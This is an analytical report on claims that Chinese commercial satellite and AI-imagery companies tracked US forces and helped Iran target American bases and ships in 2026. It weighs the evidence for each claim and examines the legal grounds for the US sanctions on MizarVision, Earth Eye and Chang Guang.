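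The number of ships is harder to judge. The US Navy has fewer than 300 warships, so Jing'an was claiming to have located over a third of the fleet when many crews would have had good reason to switch off AIS. But the company could have counted ships in port, or ships whose movements the Navy and local newspapers had announced. Nobody can check the number without a list of names, dates and positions.

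Jing'an claimed that Jingqi had recognised by January that the United States was starting its largest Middle East build-up in almost 20 years. The EurAsian Times pointed out that the scale of the build-up was common knowledge in January and February. Jing'an also describes a system that draws on "hundreds of billions" of data points. Kharon judged that figure impossible to verify independently, and even a correct figure would not show how often the system's conclusions are right.

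### Does it matter if the companies exaggerate?

American officials doubt that Chinese firms can get into stealth aircraft's communications, and the evidence on the B-2 recording supports that doubt. Analysts also told Cadell and Li that if China could watch American forces as well as the companies suggest, the capture of Maduro should not have surprised Beijing. Dennis Wilder, the former CIA official, sees the companies' publicity as a response to Beijing's failure to foresee the capture.

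Beijing's surprise is good evidence against any claim to have predicted the raid, but much weaker evidence about how well MizarVision can label aircraft. Nobody has shown that Chinese intelligence used the company's work on Venezuela, and Beijing could have known where every American ship in the Caribbean was without knowing what Trump would decide.

Wilder's theory would explain why the companies exaggerate, but so would a desire to attract business. New Space Economy reports that MizarVision announced an investment of more than 10 million yuan after its Iran pictures drew attention. Miguel Miranda, a military analyst in the Philippines, saw Jing'an's B-2 claim as marketing and told The EurAsian Times that Israel and Russia have equivalent software for combining such data.

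The sceptics doubted the companies' claims, but one official told Cadell and Li that "the big picture concern is the intent". Few people dispute the intent, since both companies advertise that they watch American forces. There is also evidence that the tools will improve. China had more than 640 commercial remote-sensing satellites in orbit by April and had launched over 120 in the previous year, according to state media figures in To Vima. More satellites mean shorter gaps between pictures, which would make a phrase like "in real time" more accurate. Wen, who doubted Jing'an's bomber route, told Kharon that using AI to turn large amounts of open data into intelligence "is the future", but named money and computing power as obstacles.

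That is a reason to keep watching the companies, but it isn't evidence that their past claims were true. Officials who believe the advertising could spend money protecting radio links that haven't been broken while neglecting aircraft that anyone can photograph. David Lin, the former State Department official, suggested to Kharon that the most telling test is whether the PLA builds such companies' products into its operations. It may have begun to, as the EurAsian Times reported that Jingqi was prominently displayed behind Xi Jinping in a Chinese New Year broadcast of his visit to the PLA's Information Support Force. The broadcast doesn't show that officers rely on the system, but the PLA was at least willing to let viewers see it.

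## Did Chinese images help Iran strike US forces?

Chinese satellite images very probably helped Iran plan attacks on American bases and check the results. Leaked documents indicate that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that runs Iran's missile programme, bought a Chinese-built satellite and used it to photograph bases around the time Iran attacked them. US officials say that Iran obtained Chinese images before a strike in July that killed three American soldiers. No public evidence shows how much the images improved the attacks. The evidence that Iran used MizarVision's AI-labelled posts is much weaker than the evidence about the satellite and images that Chinese suppliers provided directly.

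### Five steps to a proof

To prove that Chinese images helped a strike, someone would have to show that:

1. usable images of the target existed;
2. Iran could get them;
3. Iran did get them;
4. Iran used them in the strike;
5. the strike would have gone worse without them.

Evidence gets harder to find at each step. Anyone can look at a published picture, and a price list shows whether Iran could have bought one. To show that Iran obtained a particular image, an investigator needs a contract, a recovered file or an intercepted message. The fourth step requires evidence from inside the Iranian military. The fifth requires a comparison with a hypothetical strike, so even excellent evidence can only make it probable.

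An image taken after a strike can't have helped Iran carry it out, though it can help Iran aim the next one.

Most of the public evidence comes from five news reports. The ABC published the first in early April, followed by the Financial Times on 15 April, The Washington Post in May, The Wall Street Journal on 11 September and CNN two weeks later. The first two steps are fairly easy in every case, so the table covers the other three.

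| Report | Subject | Did Iran get the images? | Did Iran use them in a strike? | Would the strike have gone worse without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | MizarVision's labelled posts | Likely, since they were public | An anonymous source says so | Not shown |
| Financial Times | The satellite TEE-01B | Leaked documents indicate that it did | The dates suggest so | Not shown |
| Washington Post | Damage at 15 US sites | Iran had sharp images, but their source is unknown | Not shown for Chinese images | Not shown |
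| Wall Street Journal | The July attack in Jordan | US officials say so | US officials say so | Not shown |
| CNN | Attacks on bases and threats to ships | Anonymous sources say so | Anonymous sources say so | Sources say the images helped, but officials disagree on how much |

### MizarVision's public posts

MizarVision published labelled pictures of American bases before and during the war, and anyone could copy them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company says on its website that it "quickly identified the locations of weapons and equipment" in the region before the fighting. Someone in the Iranian military very likely looked at the pictures. But the claim that Iran used the posts to plan strikes rests mainly on an anonymous source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) who spoke to the ABC.

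Summaries of the ABC's report differ on how much the DIA had concluded. Khomenko writes in *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* that DIA officials believe the IRGC is using MizarVision's data to plan missile and drone strikes, including their routes and timing. Particle News' *Chinese Firms Use AI and Commercial Data to Track US Forces*, an aggregator's summary, says only that the company's tool could help Iran. If Khomenko is right, the DIA believes that Iran reached the fourth step, but the aggregator's wording supports only the second. Neither summary names a strike in which Iran used the posts.

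Particle News also repeats a claim that the tool could help Iran target to within about 0.3 square metres. Engineers normally give accuracy as a distance, so an area is an odd measure. A square of that area is about 55 centimetres on each side, slightly larger than the ground one pixel covers in an image with half-metre resolution. The figure may therefore describe how sharp the images are, or how precisely someone can mark a point in them.

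It can't be the accuracy of an Iranian missile, because a missile can miss even when its crew knows exactly where the target is. If the two sources of error are independent, they combine roughly like this:

typical miss = √(error in the target's position² + error in the missile's guidance²)

In an invented example, a missile's guidance is typically off by 20 metres. If the crew's estimate of the target's position is off by 5 metres, the typical miss is 20.6 metres. Cutting the error in that estimate to 0.3 metres reduces the typical miss by about 60 centimetres, to 20.0 metres. Labelled pictures would help Iran far more by showing which hangar had aircraft outside it than by locating the hangar more precisely.

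The timing of one attack is consistent with Iran having used MizarVision's posts. In *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous ?*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, Duveiller (2026) notes that MizarVision published pictures of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 27 February. Less than 48 hours later, Iranian fire hit the base and fatally wounded an American service member. Iran also attacked other sites after they appeared in MizarVision's posts, but in none of these cases does the order of events show that Iran used the pictures.

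Duveiller writes that the posts may have contributed to Iran's targeting. Later in the study, she states as fact that Iran uses this kind of labelled imagery to target its missiles and drones. She supports that claim with an 8 April article on the website Army Recognition, published three days after the ABC's report, and offers no new evidence.

The US government's accusation against MizarVision was narrower. When it sanctioned three Chinese companies in May, it accused MizarVision of publishing images, and Earth Eye and Chang Guang of supplying images to Iran, according to the Hudson Institute. American officials may know more than they announced, but they didn't publicly accuse MizarVision of selling images to Iran, even though doing so would have strengthened the case for the sanctions.

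### The satellite that Iran bought

There is much better evidence about a satellite called TEE-01B. Johnson, Andringa and colleagues reported for the Financial Times, in *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* (2026), that the IRGC's Aerospace Force had bought it from Earth Eye, a Chinese company. Earth Eye offers what it calls "in-orbit delivery", in which a satellite is launched from China and the foreign customer takes control once it is in space. TEE-01B left the Jiuquan launch centre in June 2024, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Using Chinese Satellite to Target US and GCC Countries* (2026).

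The Financial Times saw Iranian documents describing the deal, according to its article, republished in The Irish Times as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). In September 2024 the Aerospace Force agreed to pay about 250 million yuan ($36.6 million) for the satellite, its launcher, technical support and data services. An IRGC brigadier general signed the agreement. Earth Eye's website mentions one such transfer, to an unnamed country in China's Belt and Road investment programme, which Iran joined in 2021. The website lists the satellite's uses as farming, ocean monitoring, emergency management and other civilian work.

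Duveiller says Chang Guang built the satellite and describes Earth Eye as its registered owner and an intermediary, but the Financial Times says Earth Eye built it. If Duveiller is right, Chang Guang, which probably supplies images to MizarVision, also built the highest-resolution satellite Iran is known to control.

The purchase gave Iran much more detail than its own military satellites could. The table compares the satellites' estimated resolutions, using the 39.9-metre wingspan of a KC-135 tanker as an example. It also includes Khayyam, a satellite built by Russia for Iran and described in The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*.

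| Satellite | Builder | Resolution | Pixels across a KC-135's wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor-2 | Iran | 12 to 15 metres | about 3 |
| Noor-3 | Iran | about 5 metres | about 8 |
| Khayyam | Russia | about 0.7 metres | about 57 |
| TEE-01B | China | about 0.5 metres | about 80 |

A tanker aircraft is little more than a smudge in a Noor-3 image. TEE-01B can show its shape, and a trained analyst or a detector like MizarVision's could identify it. Khayyam's images are nearly as sharp, so TEE-01B may not have been Iran's only way to find aircraft.

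Iran also needed a way to control the satellite and receive its pictures. A satellite can usually send images down only when it passes within range of a ground station. Under the agreement, the IRGC could use software and stations run by Emposat, a Beijing company with a network that covers Asia, Latin America and other regions. More stations shorten the wait between taking a picture and downloading it, and make the system harder to destroy. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the Financial Times that attacks had hit Iran's own ground stations in 2025 and 2026, and that an enemy can't simply bomb a Chinese station in another country.

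The documents include lists of coordinates with times, which the Financial Times examined alongside satellite images and an analysis of the satellite's orbit. Anyone can calculate when a satellite passed over a place if its orbit is public, so a list that had TEE-01B photographing a base from the other side of the Earth would be an obvious fake. A good match makes the documents more credible, though a careful forger could do the same calculation. The newspaper doesn't identify who leaked the documents. The Maritime Executive judged that the story came from the newspaper's own investigation and not from an intelligence agency trying to influence opinion, but the leaker could still have wanted to do that.

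According to the documents, the satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there. The attack damaged five refuelling aircraft. The first picture could have shown where planes were parked, and the last could have shown the damage. The satellite also photographed Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, and places near the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain and Erbil airport in Iraq, around the time of attacks that the IRGC said it had carried out.

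These dates are strong circumstantial evidence, but if Iran photographed Prince Sultan every day of the war, some pictures were bound to fall just before an attack. The list of sites also includes an American base in Djibouti, an airport in Oman and an aluminium smelter in Bahrain, and the article reports no strikes on them. The evidence would be stronger if a complete log of the satellite's pictures showed that Iran photographed Prince Sultan more often just before an attack, which would suggest planning. An attack order that cited one of the images would prove that Iran used it to plan a strike.

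Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, says in its summary of Johnson and colleagues' article that Iran "may have used" the satellite to collect data for the 14 March strike. That is a fair reading. The Strategist's *Helping Iran, China is a party in the war* goes further and argues that the satellite and Emposat's services "must have helped" Iran target American bases. This is plausible, because a missile force that paid $36.6 million for a satellite and photographed the bases it was attacking would be unlikely to ignore the pictures, but the argument is about Iran's behaviour in general and doesn't establish what any one image contributed to any one strike.

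Emposat did not answer the Financial Times before publication. According to Duveiller, it later denied knowing that Iran was using its ground stations and said it was committed to Chinese export law and the peaceful use of space. Iran could have used the stations without the company's knowledge, for example if Emposat dealt only with Earth Eye or another intermediary. But a company that relays commands to a satellite could probably have worked out that the customer wasn't mainly interested in farming from the places the satellite photographed in March 2026.

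The founder of Emposat spent 15 years at a government space academy, and state-backed military-civil fusion funds invested in the company. A former senior Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without official approval. That is probably true, but approval for a launch in June 2024 doesn't show that officials approved attacks on American aircraft in March 2026.

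### What the damage can and can't show

In May, The Washington Post counted 228 structures and pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the pictures for the Post, called the attacks precise and said there were "no random craters indicating misses".

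However, Iranian media had published most of those pictures and had little reason to show a missile that landed in empty desert. Because most of Planet's wartime images were withheld, the Post could do little to find strikes that Iranian media had left out, so its sample can't show how often Iran missed. Cancian also said that American forces sometimes let a missile through if it was heading for something unimportant, and may have made empty parts of bases look occupied. In such cases, a precise hit could mean that Iran had poor information about the target.

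Of the 228 items, 217 (95%) were structures, many of which Iran could have found in old images. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, said that US planners had underestimated how much Iran already knew about fixed American sites. The other 11 items were equipment, which is more likely to move and therefore to require recent images. But even an aircraft can be easy to find if it parks predictably. The E-3 radar plane that Iran destroyed at Prince Sultan had repeatedly parked in the same place on an unprotected taxiway.

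The Post's work shows that Iranian media had access to sharp pictures of American bases from the start of the war. Its reporters found no sign that anyone had manipulated the pictures, but they didn't identify the satellites that took them. The article mentions that Russia gave Iran intelligence, but doesn't mention China.

Outside analysts could try to identify which satellite took a picture by comparing the picture's shadows and viewing angle with the public orbits of TEE-01B, Khayyam and the Jilin-1 satellites. A match would give Washington and its critics evidence about the supplier that both could check, but it wouldn't show that Iran had used the picture to plan an attack.

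### The attack on Muwaffaq Salti

On 17 July Iranian ballistic missiles hit housing where American troops were sleeping at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in north-eastern Jordan. The attack killed three soldiers and wounded four, according to the Wall Street Journal, though The Jerusalem Post had earlier reported four deaths. It was one of three missile attacks on the base within 24 hours and caused the first American deaths from Iranian fire since the April ceasefire.

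Citing US officials who knew the details, Bergengruen, Holliday and Seth (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *U.S. Links Chinese Satellite Imagery to Iranian Strike That Killed Three Troops* that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese entities before and after the attack. The officials said the United States had connected the images to the attack, and called this the clearest evidence so far that Chinese support for Iran had led to American deaths.

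The officials haven't explained in public how they made that connection. They might have an intercepted message in which an Iranian planner refers to one of the images, which would be strong evidence for the fourth step. If they know only that Iran obtained pictures of the base shortly before attacking it, the fourth step would be a reasonable inference. They did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. They also declined to name the suppliers, so it is unclear whether the images came from a company that the United States had already sanctioned, from a new supplier, or even from TEE-01B.

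Independent evidence supports the officials' claim that Iran had images of the base after the attack. Iran released high-resolution images of damage in three parts of the base within three days, Ynetnews reported. The Wall Street Journal checked less detailed public images and found damage to more than 20 structures in the same areas. The New York Times separately found damage at nine US-linked sites from about two weeks of attacks in July, including at least 20 structures at Muwaffaq Salti, according to The Jerusalem Post. None of this shows where Iran's images came from or what images it had before the attack.

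The officials' account does not establish the fifth step because Iran already knew the base well. It had attacked Muwaffaq Salti earlier in the war, and TEE-01B had photographed it in March. An old picture could have been enough to locate the housing block. A recent one could have helped if the Americans had moved to different housing since the spring, or if cars and other signs of activity showed which buildings were in use.

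US officials also told the Journal that Iran had aimed at manned and unmanned aircraft at the base. Recent images would be much more useful for finding aircraft, which move, than for finding buildings. But the missiles that killed the soldiers hit a residential compound. The images may therefore have contributed more to the attack on the aircraft than to the deaths, unless they showed something new about where the troops were sleeping.

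Other American officials played down outside help. A White House official told the Journal that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to strike American targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. The official did not address the images directly. Days after the attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declined to say whether China was giving Iran targeting data, but said China's actions had not changed the course of the conflict.

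Both sides may have had political motives. The Journal's article appeared less than two weeks before Trump was due to host the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Officials who wanted a tougher policy had reason to publicise the finding before the meeting, while the White House wanted good relations with Beijing. The two accounts also don't fully contradict each other, because Iran could have used Chinese images in the July attack even if they made little difference to its overall ability to hit American targets.

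### Ships in the Strait of Hormuz

The Journal's article said American officials were also examining possible Chinese help in tracking US warships. Two weeks later, CNN reported that images and other support from Chinese groups had helped Iran threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz and carry out precise strikes on bases, as part of "a dramatic improvement in Iranian targeting capabilities", according to Political Wire's *Chinese Intelligence Aiding Iran’s Targeting of U.S. Sites* (2026).

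*Iran : des groupes chinois l’aideraient à cibler les navires américains, selon CNN* (Hessoun, 2026) reports that four sources familiar with recent US intelligence assessments told CNN how the data could help Iran target ships. Some Iranian drones have heat sensors that can find a ship at the end of a flight, but their operators can't easily redirect them after launch. If the operators know where a ship is and how it is moving, they can time the launch so that the drone and the ship reach the same area together.

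Fresh information matters because ships move. Suppose a drone has to fly 90 kilometres at 180 kilometres per hour. A ship sailing at 15 knots (about 28 kilometres per hour) moves 14 kilometres in the half hour the flight takes. If the ship's last known position was already an hour old at launch, the ship will be about 42 kilometres from that position when the drone arrives. An operator who knows the ship's course can aim ahead of it, but the ship may turn or slow down.

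Ships are easier to find in the strait than in the open ocean, though, because the strait is narrow and ships follow predictable routes through it. The Chinese groups also reportedly supplied other geospatial data, which might have been more recent than the photographs. Hessoun's summary of the CNN report doesn't give the age of the information when Iran received it, so it is hard to judge how much it helped.

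Iran wasn't relying only on outside help to find ships in the strait. It also uses radars to detect passing vessels, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 1, 2026* (2026). Trump said on 1 September that American forces had struck radars that Iran was trying to rebuild. Such strikes could have made Chinese data more valuable by leaving Iran with fewer ways to follow ships itself.

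Hessoun describes a recent escort operation in the strait in which American forces intercepted more than a dozen missiles and shot down nearly 20 drones. He mentions no hit on a ship. Better information may help a crew launch a drone at the right moment, but the drone still has to get past the ship's defences.

CNN's sources also discussed the July attack in Jordan, but summaries of the report differ in how strongly they link the attack to the data. According to Hessoun's summary, information Iran obtained beforehand helped it locate the target more precisely than American officials had thought it could. Karahacıoğlu (2026), in *CNN*, a report for Turkey's Anadolu news agency, writes that the sources said the data made the attack possible. That would be a claim about the fifth step, but neither summary gives evidence that Iran could not have attacked without the data. Both say it is hard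 to know how much Chinese support mattered.

As of early December, no public account seems to be more detailed than the September reports, which are the closest American intelligence has come to connecting Chinese images with particular attacks. The documents behind those reports are still secret.

### Other reasons for Iran's success

Russia is the most important alternative explanation. The Washington Post reported early in the war that Moscow was giving Iran information about American forces, and US officials told the Wall Street Journal that this included satellite images. According to The Space Review, Russia very likely supplies Iran with images and probably operates Khayyam. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* describes a CNN interview in which Nawaf Obaid, a Saudi expert, said that Iran's use of Russian capabilities explains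 the current state of the conflict. If Russia was sending Iran sharp images of the same bases, losing the Chinese ones might have made little difference.

Iran also has agents near American bases. Lamson told the Financial Times that a satellite like TEE-01B is most powerful when planners can combine its pictures with Russian images and reports from people on the ground. An agent might notice which barracks have lights on at night, which an ordinary daytime photograph can't show, while a satellite can photograph the inside of a base that the agent sees only from the road. Evidence of Iranian spying therefore doesn't rule out Chinese help, and the two together may explain Iran's strikes better than either alone.

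Practice also matters, because by September Iranian crews had fought through two phases of the war and seen which attacks succeeded. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Karahacıoğlu, said battlefield experience had helped but attributed the improvement to help from others.

Some analysts cite the growing accuracy of Iranian strikes as evidence of Chinese help. The Watch, a security journal, calls it "open to debate" whether China was supplying targeting data directly to Iran's military, but notes that experts quoted by Al Jazeera thought it was, because the attacks had become more accurate. But satellite images are only one possible reason for better accuracy. Duveiller writes that Iranian strikes in early 2026 were much more precise than those in June 2025, and that some experts attribute this to missiles using BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. BeiDou would help a missile reach the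 coordinates its crew had chosen, whereas images would help the crew choose the right coordinates. Iran's use of BeiDou might also be a form of Chinese help, but it wouldn't be evidence that China supplied images.

The same distinction may explain why accounts of Iran's early attacks seem to conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that early Iranian strikes often missed militarily important targets and that accuracy improved over the summer. The experts who reviewed the Post's pictures thought the strikes up to mid-April were already precise. Both could be right if Iranian missiles were landing where their crews intended but the crews were sometimes aiming at unimportant buildings. Better target choices would suggest better images, better agents or more experienced planners.

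TEE-01B doesn't easily explain an improvement that began in the summer, because Iran had owned it since late 2024 and was already using it in March. Iran would have needed something new, such as another supplier, faster delivery of pictures or more skilful analysts. The images in the Wall Street Journal's report might have been part of this, but the officials didn't say when Iran began receiving them.

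More missiles may also have got through because the defenders were running low on interceptors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank, estimated that by 8 April the US military had used at least 190 THAAD and 1,060 Patriot interceptors. The Post reported that these were 53% and 43% of the prewar stocks. A force that has to save interceptors will let some missiles land, so hits can rise even if the attacker's information stays the same.

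Investigators could separate these explanations better by looking at targets that move. They could compare how often Iranian strikes hit aircraft and mobile launchers shortly after Iran received a new image with how often they hit when its latest image was several days old. If strikes soon after a new image hit much more often against similar defences, the images probably made a difference. The US military may have enough data to do this, but outsiders don't.

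### China's denials

Beijing called the Financial Times' story untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. When the newspaper asked whether the government knew of Emposat's relationship with the IRGC, China's embassy in Washington did not say. It complained of "speculative and insinuative disinformation" and said that China never does anything to escalate a conflict.

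China's government gave a similar response in September. US officials said that when they raised the images linked to the Jordan attack, their Chinese counterparts rejected the allegation and demanded evidence. The foreign ministry accused "certain parties" of trying to drag China into the conflict, Ynetnews reported. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang accused unnamed critics of "maliciously linking and smearing other countries" and said that China's cooperation with Iran complied with international law. He did not publicly deny that Chinese companies had supplied the images, but US officials say Beijing has denied it in private talks.

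The American officials who spoke to the Journal never accused the Chinese government of direct involvement, so it could deny taking part without contradicting them. Denying that any Chinese company supplied images to Iran does contradict their account. It also conflicts with the documents on TEE-01B, although China could argue that selling a satellite differs from selling pictures.

China's demand for evidence is reasonable, because Washington has published none on the July attack. Neither Beijing nor anyone else can investigate the claim without a company's name or the images. American officials might be protecting an informant or a way of intercepting messages, but they could still release some evidence without revealing how they got it, for example by naming the supplier or giving the date and satellite for one image. Showing how Iran used the images would be harder, since that information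 probably comes from inside the Iranian military.

CNN's sources did not know whether Beijing had directed the Chinese groups or knowingly ignored them. According to Karahacıoğlu, one source said recent intelligence suggested China would prefer an end to the disruption in the strait, which has raised world oil prices. China is an important buyer of Gulf oil, so ordering the groups to help Iran threaten shipping there would have hurt its own economy. That makes such an order less likely, but it doesn't explain why Beijing didn't stop the companies after months of American warnings.

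## What did the US government do, and on what legal grounds?

On 8 May 2026 the US State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies, MizarVision, Earth Eye and Chang Guang, under a 2020 order on Iran's trade in conventional arms. It accused Earth Eye of providing satellite images to Iran, and Chang Guang of taking pictures to meet Iranian requests. It accused MizarVision only of publishing images, which fits poorly with the part of the order the department cited. The sanctions bar Americans from doing business with the companies, but US officials say Iran was still getting images from Chinese suppliers in July.

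### The House committee and Airbus

Members of Congress complained about MizarVision before the State Department acted. The House Select Committee on China had already warned that Chinese companies were turning AI into a surveillance tool against American troops. In April its chairman, John Moolenaar, raised MizarVision's pictures in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (2026) quotes his main argument that publishing precise, labelled pictures of aircraft at an active base in near real time "is targeting data for enemy forces".

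Moolenaar's requests, however, concerned Airbus, the European company that he believed had taken the pictures. The committee and an outside satellite expert simulated the paths of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours. They counted a possible opportunity to take the pictures whenever a satellite was in position, could point its camera at the area and had enough daylight. The letter ruled out Planet Labs because it had denied being the source. It ruled out Chinese satellites partly because the Chinese researcher Hu Bo had told Pekingnology that the images were not theirs.

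The simulation shows that an Airbus satellite could have taken the picture, but it can't show that one did or how the picture reached MizarVision. The letter also wrongly states that Chinese satellites can't show details smaller than a metre. The sharpest Jilin-1 satellites can. Hu's separate argument, based on the satellites' orbits, doesn't depend on that mistake.

Moolenaar also connected the pictures to an Iranian strike on Prince Sultan Air Base on 27 March, which wounded at least 12 American service members, according to Fox News' *Satellite images may have tipped off Iran before US base attack*. He noted that MizarVision had identified the types of aircraft that the strike destroyed. But the company had published its pictures of the base in late February, about four weeks before the strike. If the leaked documents about Iran's own Chinese-built satellite are genuine, Iran had photographed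 the base in mid-March and needed the older pictures much less.

The letter asked for assurance that Airbus had stopped supplying such images and urged voluntary limits to keep them from Chinese buyers. Limits on Airbus would not affect Chinese companies. Kari Bingen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that those companies kept providing similar data to adversaries while American companies were holding back pictures of military movements, according to The Washington Times' *China’s space threat includes tracking U.S. troops*.

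### Three companies, three accusations

The May sanctions covered 11 organisations and three people in Iran, China, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury Department sanctioned ten of them, mostly over weapons and raw materials. The State Department sanctioned the other four, which were the three Chinese companies and the export arm of Iran's defence ministry. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 8 May gives a separate reason for each.

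| Company | What the State Department says it did | Stated connection to Iran | Part of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MizarVision | Published open-source images showing US military activity | None | Section 1(a)(ii) |
| Earth Eye | Provided satellite images | Iran received them | Section 1(a)(ii) |
| Chang Guang | Collected images of US and allied military facilities | Iran had requested images | Section 1(a)(iii) |

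The department limited all three accusations to Operation Epic Fury. It did not mention Earth Eye's reported sale of a satellite to the IRGC in 2024, which is better documented in public than any delivery of pictures. It also did not accuse the companies of acting on Beijing's orders.

The general statements that came with the sanctions were less careful. The U.S. State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), the press statement issued that day, refers to "several China-based entities" whose images enabled Iranian strikes. A reader could easily assume that MizarVision was one of them, as the law firm Steptoe did. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) states that all three companies were sanctioned for allegedly providing images to Iran's military, but the department's own entry for MizarVision doesn't make that allegation.

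### What the order covers

The legal basis is Executive Order 13949, which President Trump signed in 2020 to obstruct Iran's arms trade. It rests mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The Secretary of State decides who meets the order's conditions after consulting the Treasury, and doesn't need a court ruling first. The order also requires no advance notice, because a company could use the time to move its money out of reach.

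To apply section 1(a)(ii) to any person or company, the secretary has to find that they provided "to Iran" training, money, advice, "other services, or assistance" connected with supplying, making, maintaining or using arms.

Section 1(a)(iii) covers activity that "materially contributes to, or poses a risk of materially contributing to" the spread of arms or military items, including Iran's efforts to acquire or use them. Activity that only poses such a risk is covered, even if the company gave nothing directly to Iran.

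This difference probably explains why the State Department treated Earth Eye and Chang Guang differently. The department says Earth Eye's images went to Iran, which fits section 1(a)(ii) well if the images related to the use of weapons. It says Chang Guang took images to meet Iranian requests but doesn't say the company delivered them, so another company could have done so. Under section 1(a)(iii), the department doesn't have to show who delivered them.

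MizarVision's case is unusual because the department used the section that covers only help "to Iran" but described no dealings between the company and Iran.

### Is publishing a service "to Iran"?

The department's best argument starts with the order's broad wording. "Other services, or assistance" could include finding and labelling aircraft in a photograph, and the order doesn't require a contract or a payment. It also defines Iran as both the government and the territory, so a service that people inside the country can use might qualify.

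MizarVision published labelled pictures of American forces while Iran was firing at American bases, and it must have realised that Iranians could see them. This could count as assistance even though the pictures were public. Most people would say a company was assisting an army if it broadcast the positions of enemy aircraft every hour on an open radio channel, knowing that the army was listening.

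The department has read the order broadly in other cases too. In August it used section 1(a)(ii) against the commander of the IRGC, treating his wartime decisions as a service to Iran. It also sanctioned a spokesman for Iran's defence ministry under section 1(a)(i), which covers contributions to the arms trade, because he had publicly advocated defence partnerships. The department therefore treats public speech as possible grounds for sanctions. But both men held office in Iran, so the department did not need to decide whether their conduct was directed "to Iran".

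However, "provide to Iran" would normally mean that Iran is the recipient. If publishing to the whole world counts as providing to Iran, those words exclude almost nothing. The drafters could have left out the recipient, as they did in Section 1(a)(iii).

The broad reading would also cover far too much, including CNN's satellite picture of the burning operations centre in Kuwait, which Iranians could see too. No administration is likely to sanction CNN under an order about Iranian arms, but on this reading only the government's restraint would prevent it. MizarVision, unlike CNN, concentrated on American forces and labelled them, but section 1(a)(ii) doesn't mention a company's purpose, so distinguishing the two on that basis would require a test that isn't in the text.

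The surrounding words support the same reading. "Other services" ends a list of training, finance and advice, which one party usually provides to another. The list closely follows a 2010 UN arms embargo on Iran, which the State Department cites in its fact sheet. The UN wrote that language to stop governments and companies from helping Iran buy and operate weapons.

A further difficulty is that IEEPA doesn't let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", which include publications and photographs. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. Executive Order 13949 applies only as far as statutes allow. It expressly sets aside IEEPA's exemption for donations but doesn't mention the one for information. *OFAC Conventional Arms Activities Iran*, from TURBOFAC, a reference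 service for sanctions lawyers, describes the order as a standard one that the Treasury has yet to write into detailed regulations. There is therefore little official guidance on how the information exemption applies here.

The exemption might protect an American who reads or reposts MizarVision's pictures. It is less clear that the exemption stops the government from freezing a foreign company's assets over what it published. Images made to order for one customer would also have weaker protection than pictures that were already public.

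The case against MizarVision under section 1(a)(ii) is weak if it rests only on the public accusation. It would be much stronger if the department could show that the company knew Iranian forces were using its posts and chose what to publish accordingly. Section 1(a)(iii) would have been a more natural choice because it requires only a risk of contributing to the spread of arms, and no recipient, though a labelled photograph is still hard to describe as such a contribution.

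MizarVision could challenge the decision in an American court. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, and the government can show them classified evidence that the company never sees. The public therefore could not infer from a government win that Iran had used the posts.

*U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*, from China in Space, a newsletter on the Chinese space industry, calls the accusations against MizarVision and Chang Guang "quite vague", which is fair. The department gave no dates within the war and no images, named no bases, and didn't say who in Iran had made the requests to Chang Guang. Secrecy may explain some of these omissions for Chang Guang, but MizarVision's posts were public, so the department could have listed the ones it objected to.

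The newsletter also suggests a motive for the sanctions, but offers no evidence for it. Both companies were still sharing pictures of the Middle East after American companies had stopped, which made it harder for Washington to hide the damage to its bases. The Washington Post published its article on the damage a day before the sanctions, but two departments could hardly have prepared sanctions on 14 targets overnight.

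### What sanctions do to a company

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American sanctions list. Listing a company freezes any of its property that is in the United States or held by an American person or business. Americans may not give the company money, goods or services, or accept any from it, unless OFAC issues a licence or an exemption applies. The ban covers foreign branches of American companies and payments that pass through the United States, as many dollar transfers do. The freeze also applies to any business at least half owned by sanctioned companies.

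The sanctions prohibit American companies from selling MizarVision satellite images, software subscriptions or cloud computing time, and American customers from paying for its reports. Vantor and Planet had already said they weren't supplying it, but they could have changed their policies, and supplying it is now illegal. The sanctions also ban deals designed to evade them, which would cover an American who knowingly sold to MizarVision through a middleman. The Chinese government body that reportedly owns 5.5% of the company isn't affected, because the ownership rule applies to what a sanctioned company owns, not to its shareholders.

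Foreign suppliers such as Airbus also have reason to be careful, because the order lets the Treasury sanction anyone who provides goods or services to a company on the list. A large manufacturer with American customers would be unwise to risk that to sell a few satellite images. But if MizarVision can manage with Jilin-1 images, it can buy them from Chang Guang in yuan, and neither company needs an American bank.

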